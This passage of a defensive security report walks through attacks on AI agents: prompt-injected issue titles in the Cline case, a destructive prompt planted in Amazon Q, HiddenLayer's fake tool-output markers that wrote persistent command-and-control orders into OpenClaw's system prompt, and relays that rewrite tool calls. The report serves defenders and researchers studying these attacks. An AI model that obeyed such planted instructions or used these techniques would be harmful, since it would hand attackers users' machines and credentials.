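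News reports also differ on what Amazon concluded "with moderate confidence". Cybernews applies the phrase to a link with several China-related groups, while IBTimes UK applies it to the use of ARTEX. Cybernews's account fits better with Moses's summary, which names ARTEX without that qualification.

The FBI alert covers more than the theft of AI keys. According to Cybernews, it summarises 11 earlier reports and adds no new incidents. The attacks it covers include the theft of personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and an attack on customers of a cloud backup service. Accounts of the alert differ on the second attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that it enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream customer environments, while IBTimes UK counts these as attempted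 sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

The most direct way to protect a gateway is to require a working login and keep strangers from reaching the server over the internet. The FBI's advice, listed in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), includes inventorying every application exposed to the internet, restricting cloud administration to trusted networks and scanning for exposed secrets. Limiting where a token works would also help. Columbus Post describes a case investigated by the internet company Cloudflare, in which attackers obtained a token that worked from any address and had no rate limit. They used it to request about 400 database copies in an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any request succeeded.

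The thefts continued after Autumn-27 removed the tool from GitHub on 8 October following reports of abuse. Copies remained in circulation, and Amazon's decoys kept capturing agents' requests for another four weeks. Amazon's published findings do not establish how many working keys the attackers collected or how much the keys' owners paid.

### The cases side by side

Okta's tester still had to mislead the agent after taking over its owner's account, while the ARTEX operators never had to influence a victim's model.

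| Case | What the attacker held first | Influence over a model | What he gained | Control that would have stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta's test, 2026 | The user's Telegram account, by assumption | Persuasion, then a reset | A refresh token | Keeping the token off the agent's computer |
| METR, March 2026 | Nothing, because the login check had failed | A direct request | A provider key and about $600,000 worth of model use | A login check that fails closed |
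| Storm-2139, 2024 (alleged) | Azure customers' exposed credentials | Altered safeguards | AI access to resell | Revoking the credentials, account by account |
| Permiso's decoy, 2024 | A cloud key published on purpose | Jailbreaks | More than 75,000 prompts in two days | Revoking the key on the day of the leak |
| ARTEX key thefts, 2026 | Nothing, a default password or a leaked key | None over the victims' models | A pool of provider keys of unknown size | Working logins and no public access to gateways |

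## Attacks that began with text or code the AI system read

Anyone with a free GitHub account can report a bug to an open-source project or propose a change to its code. Projects handle these submissions with automated jobs, and some have a language model read them first. Other automated jobs publish the software and hold a credential that lets them send a new version to every user. A stranger who gets from a job that handles submissions to one that publishes software can put his own code on thousands of computers without stealing anything beforehand.

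### The unauthorized Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort new bug reports. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening a report, and that the agent could run shell commands.

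The title of each report went straight into the model's prompt. The security researcher Adnan Khan describes in *Clinejection* how he tested this in a copy of the project. He wrote a title that presented installing a program as a necessary setup step, and the model ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant in the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, but installing software is routine for a coding agent.

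On GitHub, the agent could read the code and write to bug reports, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. The weak point was a cache, a store of software components that all of a project's automated jobs share to save time. Code running in the bug-report job could push genuine components out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. The job that built Cline's nightly test version loaded components from the same cache and held the publishing credentials. These credentials also worked for regular releases, because npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, ties a token to a package, not to a type of release.

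Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes the company removed the AI jobs and began replacing its credentials.

By then someone else had probably found the same weakness. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly builds had failed in a way typical of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page they checked didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

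The release was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats an estimate by the security company StepSecurity that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. The harm was small because the attacker changed nothing else in the package and OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), adds that the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

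The evidence does not establish that a single attack ran from a bug report to the release. Cline confirms the flaw in the bug-report job and the misuse of the npm token, but Rizwan describes the steps between them only as something an attacker could do. Khan presumes that whoever published the release had exploited the flaw he found, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that no one has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

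Removing the agent's shell access would have closed the route Khan found, and an agent that sorts bug reports can do its job by reading files and posting comments. Revoking the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release, no matter how the thief had obtained the token. Cline now tests that old credentials no longer work. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now includes a signed record of the job that built it.

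### A prompt inside an Amazon product

In July 2025, seven months before the Cline release, Amazon published a version of its coding assistant in which an attacker had hidden instructions for an AI tool. The affected software was version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the attacker's code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool when the user launched the extension. The instructions were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025).

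The attacker broke in through AWS's build service, and no model was involved. AWS (2025) explains that the service could automatically run the code in a proposed change, even one submitted by a stranger. Such code could search the build environment's memory for the token that gave the service access to the project. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS concedes that this token had permissions it should not have had. The attacker used the token to add his code to the project, and the next release automatically included it.

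He had made a syntax error, so the code never ran. AWS concluded that it had changed nothing in customers' environments. No model received the prompt, and nobody knows whether Amazon Q would have followed it. Had the code worked, the model's guardrails and any approval requests in the command-line tool would have been the main remaining obstacles, because the code had already passed through the project, the release process and the user's editor as Amazon's own.

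A token with read-only access to the project would have stopped the attack. AWS also advises customers not to build outsiders' proposals automatically, or to limit automatic builds to a list of trusted users. Such lists are easy to get wrong. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that the filters on four of its own open-source projects were too loose, so an outsider could have acquired an account number that passed the check.

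### Nx and the AI tools on victims' machines

On 26 August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a software build tool with about six million installs a week, and this time the malicious code ran.

The attackers again got in through a title. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that an automated job checked the titles of proposed changes and passed each one to a shell without cleaning it, so the shell ran any commands in the title. The job's token could change the project as well as read it, because Nx still used a GitHub default that GitHub had replaced for new projects in 2023. The attackers used the token to replace a build script with their own and start the publishing job, which gave them the npm token.

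Nx and Cline both let a title written by a stranger trigger commands, but only Nx could fix the underlying flaw. A programmer can pass a title to a shell as plain data, so that the shell doesn't run any of it as a command. There is no equivalent way to separate data from instructions in a prompt, so Cline had to remove the agent.

The infected packages searched each computer for keys, tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini if the victim had them. The malware already ran with the user's rights, so these tools gave it no new permissions, but they might have helped it identify files worth taking. Strumpflohner reports only that the malware attempted to use them, so how much they contributed to the thefts is unknown. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools this way. That is true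 of malware that ran, but the code in Amazon Q had a similar design a month earlier.

The malware then uploaded what it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) counted at least 1,400 people with such a repository. The infected versions were available for four hours according to Nx, and just over five according to Kurmi.

As a safeguard, Nx's genuine packages carried a signed record of the project and job that had produced them. The infected packages had no such record, which helped Nx's staff see that they had not come from Nx's own system. npm still let people install them. Nx has since stopped using npm tokens and now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. After the Cline release six months later, Plate was still urging maintainers to switch off publishing with traditional tokens.

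### MITRE's four OpenClaw cases

MITRE published its investigation of four ways to attack OpenClaw eight days before the Cline release put that agent on users' computers. None of the four started with a stolen account, unlike Okta's test of the same agent.

| Case, 2026 | Starting point | The model's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages, 25 January | A page left open to the internet | It answered the researcher and ran commands for him | Keys to connected services, and full control of the agent's container |
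| Poisoned skill, 26 January | An add-on in a public registry | It followed a prompt hidden in the add-on | The attacker's code on the user's computer |
| One-click takeover, 1 February | A link that the owner clicks | Little, because the attack changed the agent's settings | Approvals switched off, and commands run outside the sandbox |
| Remote control, 3 February | A web page that the agent reads | It followed planted instructions | Lasting orders to fetch tasks from the researchers' server |

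The first case resembles the theft from METR. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, whose title uses an earlier name for OpenClaw, reproduces the details of MITRE's record. The researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find hundreds of control pages. Those pages showed the agent's settings, which included Anthropic keys and tokens for Telegram and Slack in plain text. A working login would have kept him out, and storing the keys elsewhere would have limited what he found.

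In the second case, the researchers published a skill, a type of add-on that OpenClaw runs with all of the agent's privileges. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads in an hour but links this number to flaws in the registry's interface, so the downloads may not represent real users. Running each skill in a sandbox, with only the permissions it needs, would have contained this one.

The one-click takeover was mostly a conventional attack on a web application. According to PromptRiskDB, a script on the researchers' page opened the owner's OpenClaw control page in the background and directed it to connect to their server. This gave them enough access to turn off the agent's requests for confirmation. The fix was a software repair, and better model training would not have helped.

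The fourth case relied on the model throughout. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* describes how the security company HiddenLayer set up a web page and had a user ask OpenClaw to summarise it. Text on the page imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate a tool's output from the user's messages, so the user appeared to have approved a command. The model then ran a script from HiddenLayer's server, which added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. After that, the agent fetched new tasks from the server whenever its owner greeted it.

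ZombieAgent also received instructions from outside, but it stored its rules in ChatGPT's memory. HiddenLayer's text moved from a web page to the system prompt, which took it further up the ranking of sources that models learn to trust.

MITRE found that three techniques recur across the cases: prompt injection (direct and indirect), calls to the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. In its view, defenders should concentrate on such frequently used techniques. Four cases are a small basis for that advice, and researchers staged all of them within ten days of one another. These are therefore the techniques that security researchers tried first in a newly popular agent, and criminals may come to use others.

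MITRE recommends guardrails, narrower tool permissions and human approval for the first two techniques. For changes to configuration, it lists the defence as still under investigation. Storing the settings where the agent's account can't change them would have kept HiddenLayer's instructions out of the system prompt, but the agent could no longer have updated its task list. This wouldn't have stopped the one-click takeover, which changed the settings through the owner's control page.

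### LiteLLM and the software between agent and model

An attacker positioned between an agent and its model can also change what the agent does. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) traces this to a stolen token for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The attackers had obtained the token through an earlier compromise of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Scanners often run in the same build system as the publishing credentials, so a compromised scanner can expose them.

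*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the LiteLLM attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one with the same name. The remedy depends on which account is right. Publishing without long-lived tokens would have blocked the route Crosley describes, while specifying where each package must come from protects against dependency confusion. Crosley relies on earlier reporting rather than his own investigation, so the question isn't settled.

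By either account, whoever controls the gateway can both read and alter the model's answers. Crosley also describes a LiteLLM flaw that attackers could exploit without a compromised package. Until the developers fixed it in August 2026, any logged-in user could make the gateway send its provider keys to any server they chose.

### Relay services that rewrite tool calls

Many developers send their requests to AI providers through relay services run by strangers. These services are often cheaper than the providers, or are available in countries where direct access is difficult. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how they work. The customer presents a credential issued by the relay. The relay picks a provider account from its pool, adds that account's key and forwards the request. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the relay, but the relay itself has the whole exchange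 as readable text.

A dishonest relay can alter the model's response before it reaches the customer's agent. If the model returns a harmless call to install a package, the relay can replace the package's name with the name of its own package, and the agent will install it with the developer's permissions. The model's training and system prompt can't prevent this, because the change happens after the model has answered.

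Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones to measure how often relays do such things. They ran a coding agent through each relay in a sandbox, executed every tool call it returned, and exposed decoy credentials to the relays.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
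| Used a decoy key for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the relays tampered with tool calls. The real share in this sample may be higher, because some relays attack only under conditions that a test can miss. One waited for 50 requests before it attacked. Another attacked only agents that ran without asking for approval, and only on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. The figures don't apply to relays in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers left out services for large companies. The sample also had only one dishonest paid relay, which is too few to show whether paying makes a customer safer.

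None of the four agent programs that Liu and colleagues tested, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, checked whether an answer had been altered in transit. Nearly all the altered calls reached the program in a valid form, though an approval request or a sandbox could still have prevented them from running.

The researchers then tried defences on artificial examples. A rule that allowed downloads and package installations only from approved lists blocked every attack, along with 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the rule got past it every time, for instance by placing code on an approved site. Software that looked for unusual tool calls caught 89% of plain attacks but only about half of the disguised ones. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) defines subtler versions in which a language model polishes the injected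 content, which would probably be even harder to spot.

A more reliable remedy would be for the model provider to sign each answer, so that the agent could detect any change. Liu and colleagues know of no major provider that does this for tool calls. Signing also would not stop the relay from copying secrets in the requests. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running relays inside sealed hardware whose software customers can verify. This would address both reading and rewriting, but the relay's operator would have to cooperate. Developers who can connect directly to the provider can avoid both problems by doing so.

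### Credentials that started the next attack

EchoLeak ended when the data reached the attacker's server. In most of these later cases, the attacker obtained a credential that let them start another attack elsewhere.

| Credential taken | What it opened | What would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's build token | An official release containing the attacker's code | A token that could only read |
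| Nx's GitHub token | The publishing job and its npm token | The read-only default for automated jobs |
| Nx's npm token | Infected packages on users' computers | Publishing without long-lived tokens |
| Nx users' GitHub tokens | Their private repositories, which became public | Each user revoking the token in time |
| Cline's npm token | The unauthorized release | Revoking the right token |
| LiteLLM's PyPI token, on Crosley's account | A gateway that carries other companies' requests | Publishing without long-lived tokens |
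| Decoy cloud keys sent through relays | Amazon's services, in the researchers' name | Keeping keys out of what the model reads |

Publishing tokens extend a campaign the most, because one token lets attackers put code on many computers that each hold further credentials. They also make recovery harder. Nx ended the misuse of its npm token by revoking it within hours, but the tokens then at risk belonged to more than a thousand separate people. Two days after the infected release, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, attackers were using stolen GitHub tokens to log in to victims' accounts and publish their private code.

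Stolen model keys can feed the same cycle. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups that relay operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens through it, including more than seven coding sessions whose contents the researchers could have read. The researchers also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other relays sent about 2 billion tokens of customer traffic through them.

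That traffic came from 440 coding sessions and contained 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a criminal in the researchers' place could have taken over those computers as well as stolen the credentials. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that a request may cross several relays before reaching the provider. The customer chooses only the first, so the 99 credentials' owners could not know who had seen their credentials or that they needed to revoke them.

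## Detecting and containing a campaign in progress

A company whose credentials leak through a stranger's relay may never find out. The retailer has a better chance of detecting an attack on its own support agent, because the login page, the mail server, the agent's application and the payment service all keep records. But an attacker can pass through all four without leaving an entry that looks suspicious.

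### Why each stage looks ordinary

In the second route through the retailer's agent, a stranger's complaint made the agent send an employee a fake login link, and the attacker then approved large refunds in her name. The attack passed every check. The mail server recorded a message from the support address to a colleague, the login page recorded a correct password and code, and the payment service recorded refunds that an employee had approved.

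Some attackers split their work into steps that look harmless. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The hackers gave the model small steps that seemed legitimate and presented the whole job as routine security testing. They used the model as a tool rather than targeting it, but the retailer's filters have the same weakness, because a filter that scores one email at a time can't detect what several steps add up to. Anthropic expects it to become harder to tell how dangerous a user is from what they ask a model to do.

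### One record for the whole task

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argues that monitoring has to connect related activity instead of judging each action in isolation. The retailer could do this by giving each task a number when an employee starts the agent. The application would attach that number to every tool call, together with the employee's session, the agent's identity and the source of the text the agent had read. The mail server and the payment service would store the number too. An analyst could then put the entries from all the systems in one list:

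| Time | Session | Source of the agent's input | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Employee 1, usual laptop | Complaint from an unknown sender | Agent looks up one order |
| 10:02 | Same session and task | Same complaint | Agent emails a web link to employee 2 |
| 10:31 | Employee 2, unfamiliar address | None | Login with the right password and code |
| 10:34 | Employee 2, same new session | Typed instructions | Agent looks up nine expensive orders |
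| 10:36 | Same | Typed instructions | Agent requests nine refunds as store credit, all to one address |
| 10:37 | Same | None | Employee 2's account approves all nine |

An analyst who starts from the approvals can work back to the new session, then to the link, then to the complaint that caused the agent to send it. The retailer can also set an alert for the sequence: an outsider's text enters a task, the agent sends a link to an employee, and that employee has a new session within the hour. The link alone might justify an alert, since this agent has little reason to write to staff.

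The joined record does not capture the theft of the password, because the employee typed it into a page on the attacker's server, where the retailer keeps no logs. If the attacker had worked through the employee's own browser, the session and the laptop would have looked familiar, and the only sign of the attack would have been refunds that no order record supported. The record is also worth stealing if it contains whole emails, so it should hold message numbers and sources instead, in a store where the agent and the console's administrators can add entries but not change them.

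### From a leaked key to administrator access in eight minutes

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an Amazon cloud account that the security company Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The attacker searched for public storage folders with names typical of AI tools, and found working test credentials in folders that held documents for AI models. The credentials belonged to an account that had broad read access to the victim's systems and could change the code of small programs that Amazon runs on demand.

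The attacker first tried to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin" and failed. He then replaced the code of one of the small programs. That program ran with administrator rights, which he lacked, so it became a confused deputy and created a new key for an administrator on his behalf. He needed three versions of the code, because the first targeted a user called adminGH who, despite the name, was not an administrator. The attack took eight minutes from the theft of the credentials to the successful run.

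Brucato and Clark suspect that a language model wrote the code and helped with decisions. The attacker tried to access accounts with invented numbers such as 123456789012, and one script refers to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist.

The attacker then copied stored secrets, source code and logs, and ran nine AI models at the victim's expense. He also rented a GPU machine at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, for unknown reasons. Sysdig counted 19 identities, but 14 of these were sessions under six roles and the other five were user accounts, so he controlled 11 distinct roles and users. He also looked for AI agents, but the victim had none.

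### What the published attack times measure

Other published times are shorter or longer than eight minutes, but they measure different intervals. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr used decoy credentials to measure how quickly a thief tries a stolen key. The FBI's notice on ARTEX, the open-source attack tool, mentions intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that these were the fastest cases, not an average.

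The longest time, under six hours, comes from an attack that Google's Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security. The attacker had broken into one organisation's cloud and used it to steal credentials from others. In that time he planned, built and ran the operation with an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents managed the scanning, fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without his help, and he obtained thousands of credentials.

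| Time | Starts when | Ends when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | A decoy server issues a key | The thief first tries to run a model with it | Two timed runs (hrbrmstr) |
| About 8 minutes | The attacker takes a working credential | His code creates an administrator's key | One intrusion (Sysdig) |
| Under 3 hours | The attacker begins targeting a victim | He has privileged access | The fastest ARTEX intrusions (FBI) |
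| Under 6 hours | An attacker inside one cloud starts planning | He has harvested thousands of outside credentials | One campaign (Google) |

The six hours include building the software, so a second campaign with the same software would probably take less time. The three hours include finding a way in, whereas Sysdig's attacker already had a credential when the eight minutes began. None of these times marks the point when it became too late to act. After eight minutes, Sysdig's attacker had an administrator's key but had not yet used it, and a quick response to the new key could have prevented some of what followed.

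A fast attack can also go unnoticed for a long time, as METR's stolen key did for three weeks. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division, quoted in OODA Loop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter*, says that attacks still follow the same basic steps but at "an incredible speed". If he is right, defenders can keep looking for familiar signs, but they will have to automate more of the search. The attack times may already be out of date, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* described a growing move to autonomous groups of agents in November 2026.

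### Signals and what they miss

The FBI advises companies to watch for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to credentials or privileges, and large data transfers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Attackers can easily disguise bursts of requests. The attacker Sysdig described changed network address with every request and spread the work over many identities, so a rule that counted requests per address would have detected almost nothing.

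| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A new identity or key | An administrator account that the intruder creates for himself | A thief in an existing session, who creates nothing |
| First use of a model | Calls to models that nobody in the company uses | Calls to the model the company uses every day |
| A spending spike | A reseller who uses a stolen key heavily | Slow theft from a customer with large bills |
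| Prompt logging switched off | An intruder who hides what he asks | An account where logging was never on |
| An unusual order of tool calls | A link to staff right after a stranger's complaint | A false refund made in the same order as an honest one |
| A new outgoing destination | Data sent to an unknown server | Data sent through an approved service |

Amazon's Bedrock can record the prompts and answers that pass through it. The attacker Sysdig observed checked this setting, found recording off, and only then ran the models. Because recording was already off, an alert for someone disabling it would not have fired. But the check left an entry in the account's general activity log, and Sysdig has seen the same check in earlier thefts of model access. Few ordinary users have a reason to make it, so defenders can treat it as a useful signal even where the company records no prompts.

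Watching outgoing connections would not have exposed the theft of the administrator's key either, because the altered program returned the key as its normal output. In Google's six-hour case, the attack traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it appeared legitimate to the companies under attack.

Some intruders also avoid the model provider's monitoring. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running freely available models inside its victims' clouds. Commercial model providers then have no prompts to inspect, and the victim's best clue is the computing power the models use. CyberInsider (2026) recommends monitoring for unusual computing activity and unusual use of AI services.

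### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key, but nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. Any attempt to use it is therefore strong evidence of theft, stronger than an unusual login.

In an experiment by hrbrmstr, a few public servers offered settings files that seemed to contain Amazon keys. The keys belonged to a role whose policy denied every action that needs permission. When a thief tried one, Amazon refused the request, and a monitoring service sent the researcher an alert.

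Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, six machines rented from Google's cloud took 52 or 53 sets of these keys (hrbrmstr gives both numbers). They searched for Amazon keys and the settings files of AI coding tools. They posed as the web crawlers of AI companies and rotated through 43 to 473 false names per run. A website can detect this by checking whether the visitor's network address belongs to the company it claims to be from.

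On 29 August one of the machines made 19 attempts to run Amazon's cheapest text model, starting ten seconds after the server issued the key. On 3 September another made a single attempt, also after ten seconds. All 20 attempts failed. The thief may have been checking keys before selling them, looking for free model use, or finding out what else each key could open. Replacing keys every night would have been hours too late to stop any of these, whereas an alert from a decoy arrives before the thief has finished.

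Two timed runs are little evidence of how fast thieves usually act, and hrbrmstr could not tell whether the machines belonged to one person or several. A decoy key also does nothing if the thief never finds it, or keeps it without trying it.

The retailer could put a decoy payment token in a file on the machine where its agent runs. It could also add a fake customer to the order database, with an email address controlled by its security staff. An honest customer's question would never lead the agent to that record, but a request for all recent orders would, and the agent might then email that address. An attacker who opens only a few real orders would avoid the fake record.

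### The order of containment

Once staff are reasonably sure an attack is under way, they should first stop further harm and then remove whatever would let the attacker return.

1. **Cut the tools.** An administrator blocks the agent's access at the payment service, the order database and the mail server. The attacker may still influence the agent, but he can't turn that influence into refunds. The block belongs at those services because a thief who has copied the agent's tokens doesn't need the agent. Staff can undo it in minutes if the alarm was false.
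2. **Revoke sessions and tokens.** Staff end every session involved and cancel the tokens, including tokens that renew others and any that someone created after the attack began. They should do this all at once, because an intruder with one remaining administrator identity can create more.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy the login records, the record of tool calls, the suspicious emails and the agent's memory in its current state, before anyone cleans up.
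4. **Check memory and stored instructions.** These include the system prompt, saved notes, settings files, the document store and the mailbox. If planted text remains, a restarted agent could hand its new credentials to the attacker.
5. **Rotate whatever the agent could read.** Staff replace every secret within the agent's reach, whether or not the logs show that it read them.

The FBI's advice differs on when to revoke credentials. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), the bureau tells companies to preserve login logs and other evidence first, without delaying urgent containment. This order makes sense because an attacker who loses one session may use another to delete his traces. But he can still use his access while the company copies files.

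A retailer that already copies its logs to a separate system can revoke credentials immediately, because the evidence is safe. One that doesn't should cut off the agent's tools, quickly copy the logs and then revoke credentials, which fits the FBI's advice. The FBI's notice is about attackers who use agents, so the steps of cutting off an agent's tools and checking its memory are based on how agents work, not on the notice.

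The FBI also advised customers affected by the ARTEX attack on ConnectWise's backup service to review their logs back to at least 1 October. The notice appeared on 13 November, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would already have lost almost two weeks of that period.

Defenders searching for stored instructions have to check places that people rarely open. SiliconANGLE describes malware that steals credentials and puts files in the hidden folders of AI coding tools, where the tools treat them as ordinary project files. For similar reasons, CyberInsider advises companies to treat an agent's configuration files as sensitive.

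The retailer should rotate more than the agent's three tokens, because the mailbox may contain a supplier's password in an old message or a reset link for the parcel carrier's account. Thieves try stolen keys quickly, so staff should cancel any key that can spend money or create accounts without waiting for the memory check. They can issue the replacement later. They should also test that the old key no longer works, a lesson Cline's staff learned after deleting the wrong token.

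### Why changing the password may not remove the attacker

Suppose the retailer's staff notice the strange approvals and respond only by changing employee 2's password. In some systems, an open session continues after a password change, so the attacker can keep approving refunds. Even if the session ends, the complaint is still in the mailbox, where the agent can read it again.

The attacker Sysdig described had prepared several ways to return. He had made new keys for four existing users and created an administrator account, and replacing the test credentials he started with would have left both in place. He had also uploaded files for a public web address that would issue new model credentials to anyone who visited it, but he lost access before he could set it up. Another of his scripts would have started a server that he could have reached over the internet without any Amazon credential.

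### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

Infosecurity Magazine reports that ARTEX makes noisy traffic that may set off alerts, but works so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. This speed is the main argument for letting software act without waiting for a person. In a phishing attack described in Darktrace's *From Rockstar2FA to FlowerStorm*, the company's software recommended blocking a suspicious address and disabling a user's account, but the customer had set it to wait for human approval. Darktrace says full automation would have blocked the connections immediately. However, Darktrace sells the software, and the example doesn't show how often full automation would have locked out an innocent employee.

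How often an alarm is real depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If there are *a* attacks among *n* ordinary tasks, and a rule catches a share *d* of the attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the ordinary tasks, the proportion of alarms that are real is

*da* / (*da* + *fn*)

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 60,000 emails a month, one of which is a serious attack. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate emails produces 300 false alarms a month, so about one alarm in 330 is real. A rule based on the joined record might catch only 70% of attacks but wrongly flag one task in 100,000. More than half of its alarms would be real.

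An automatic response is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected cost of stopping legitimate work. If each false alarm costs $20 in delays and staff time, acting on the filter's alarms is worthwhile only if it saves more than about $6,700 per real attack. For the joined rule, the threshold is about $17.

The harm also depends on what the software stops. Holding one suspicious refund for half an hour does little harm, as does ending a session that an employee can restart by logging in. Shutting down the whole agent during the Christmas rush could delay thousands of customers, and anyone who discovered which words triggered the shutdown could cause one by email. The retailer should let software pause the suspicious task but have a person decide whether to shut down the whole agent, unless money is leaving faster than that person can respond.

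Companies can also have an AI system sort the alarms. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four-day intrusion* cites a US hospital network that saves close to 200 staff hours a month by letting an agent close false phishing reports, a figure from a customer story that Microsoft published. An agent that sorts alarms has to read text that attackers wrote, so they can try to manipulate it too. SiliconANGLE reports that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code below. A company that uses such a scanner should treat a refusal as an alarm.

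## Which stage to break

A company can prepare for every stage of an attack, but money and staff time spent on one stage can't be spent on another. In their 2011 paper on the kill chain, Hutchins and colleagues wrote that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary", because an attacker has to complete every stage. On that view, the retailer should concentrate on the stage it can block most reliably for the least money.

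This reasoning is correct if only one route leads to the target. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a game in which a defender guards points on a map of attack paths. When there is a single path, the defender can cut the attacker off by guarding any point on it, and the best point is the one closest to the target. If there are several paths, the defender has to guard a set of points that together block them all.

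### What the claim takes for granted

The claim rests on four premises, and each has failed in at least one known attack on an AI system.

Blocking one stage stops an attack only if every route passes through that stage. The thieves who took the Drift chatbot's tokens bypassed its model, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped them. Routes can also split partway through an attack. In two cases from *The Promptware Kill Chain*, against Claude's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin, planted text led to ordinary remote-control malware with its own connection to the attacker. Stopping those agents from fetching new instructions would not have ended the attacker's control.

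The control also has to work. In the attack known as ForcedLeak, researchers got around a Salesforce agent's list of approved sites by paying $5 for an expired domain that was still on the list.

A third premise is that the attacker can't use what he gained before the stage was blocked. Cline removed its vulnerable bug-sorting agent on 9 February 2026, but eight days later someone used a publishing token they already held. Planted text can also outlast a repair. A month after OpenAI closed the image leak in ChatGPT, another attack used the same memory to store an instruction to keep fetching new orders from pages on GitHub.

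Finally, defenses at different stages should not all fail from one cause. In the one-click takeover of OpenClaw that MITRE studied, access to the agent's control page let researchers get past both its approval requests and its sandbox.

Hutchins and colleagues themselves wanted measures at every stage, not a single control.

### Five tries or two hundred

Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of stealing a support employee's session. With the session, he tries to get the retailer's agent to issue an improper refund. Each try has a 0.1 chance of getting past the guardrail and a 0.5 chance of passing a check on the tool call, so it succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the tries are independent, his overall chance with *n* tries is

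0.3 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

These numbers are invented, but they show how the stages interact.

| Situation | 5 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 6.8% | 30.0% |
| Guardrail fails half as often | 3.6% | 29.8% |
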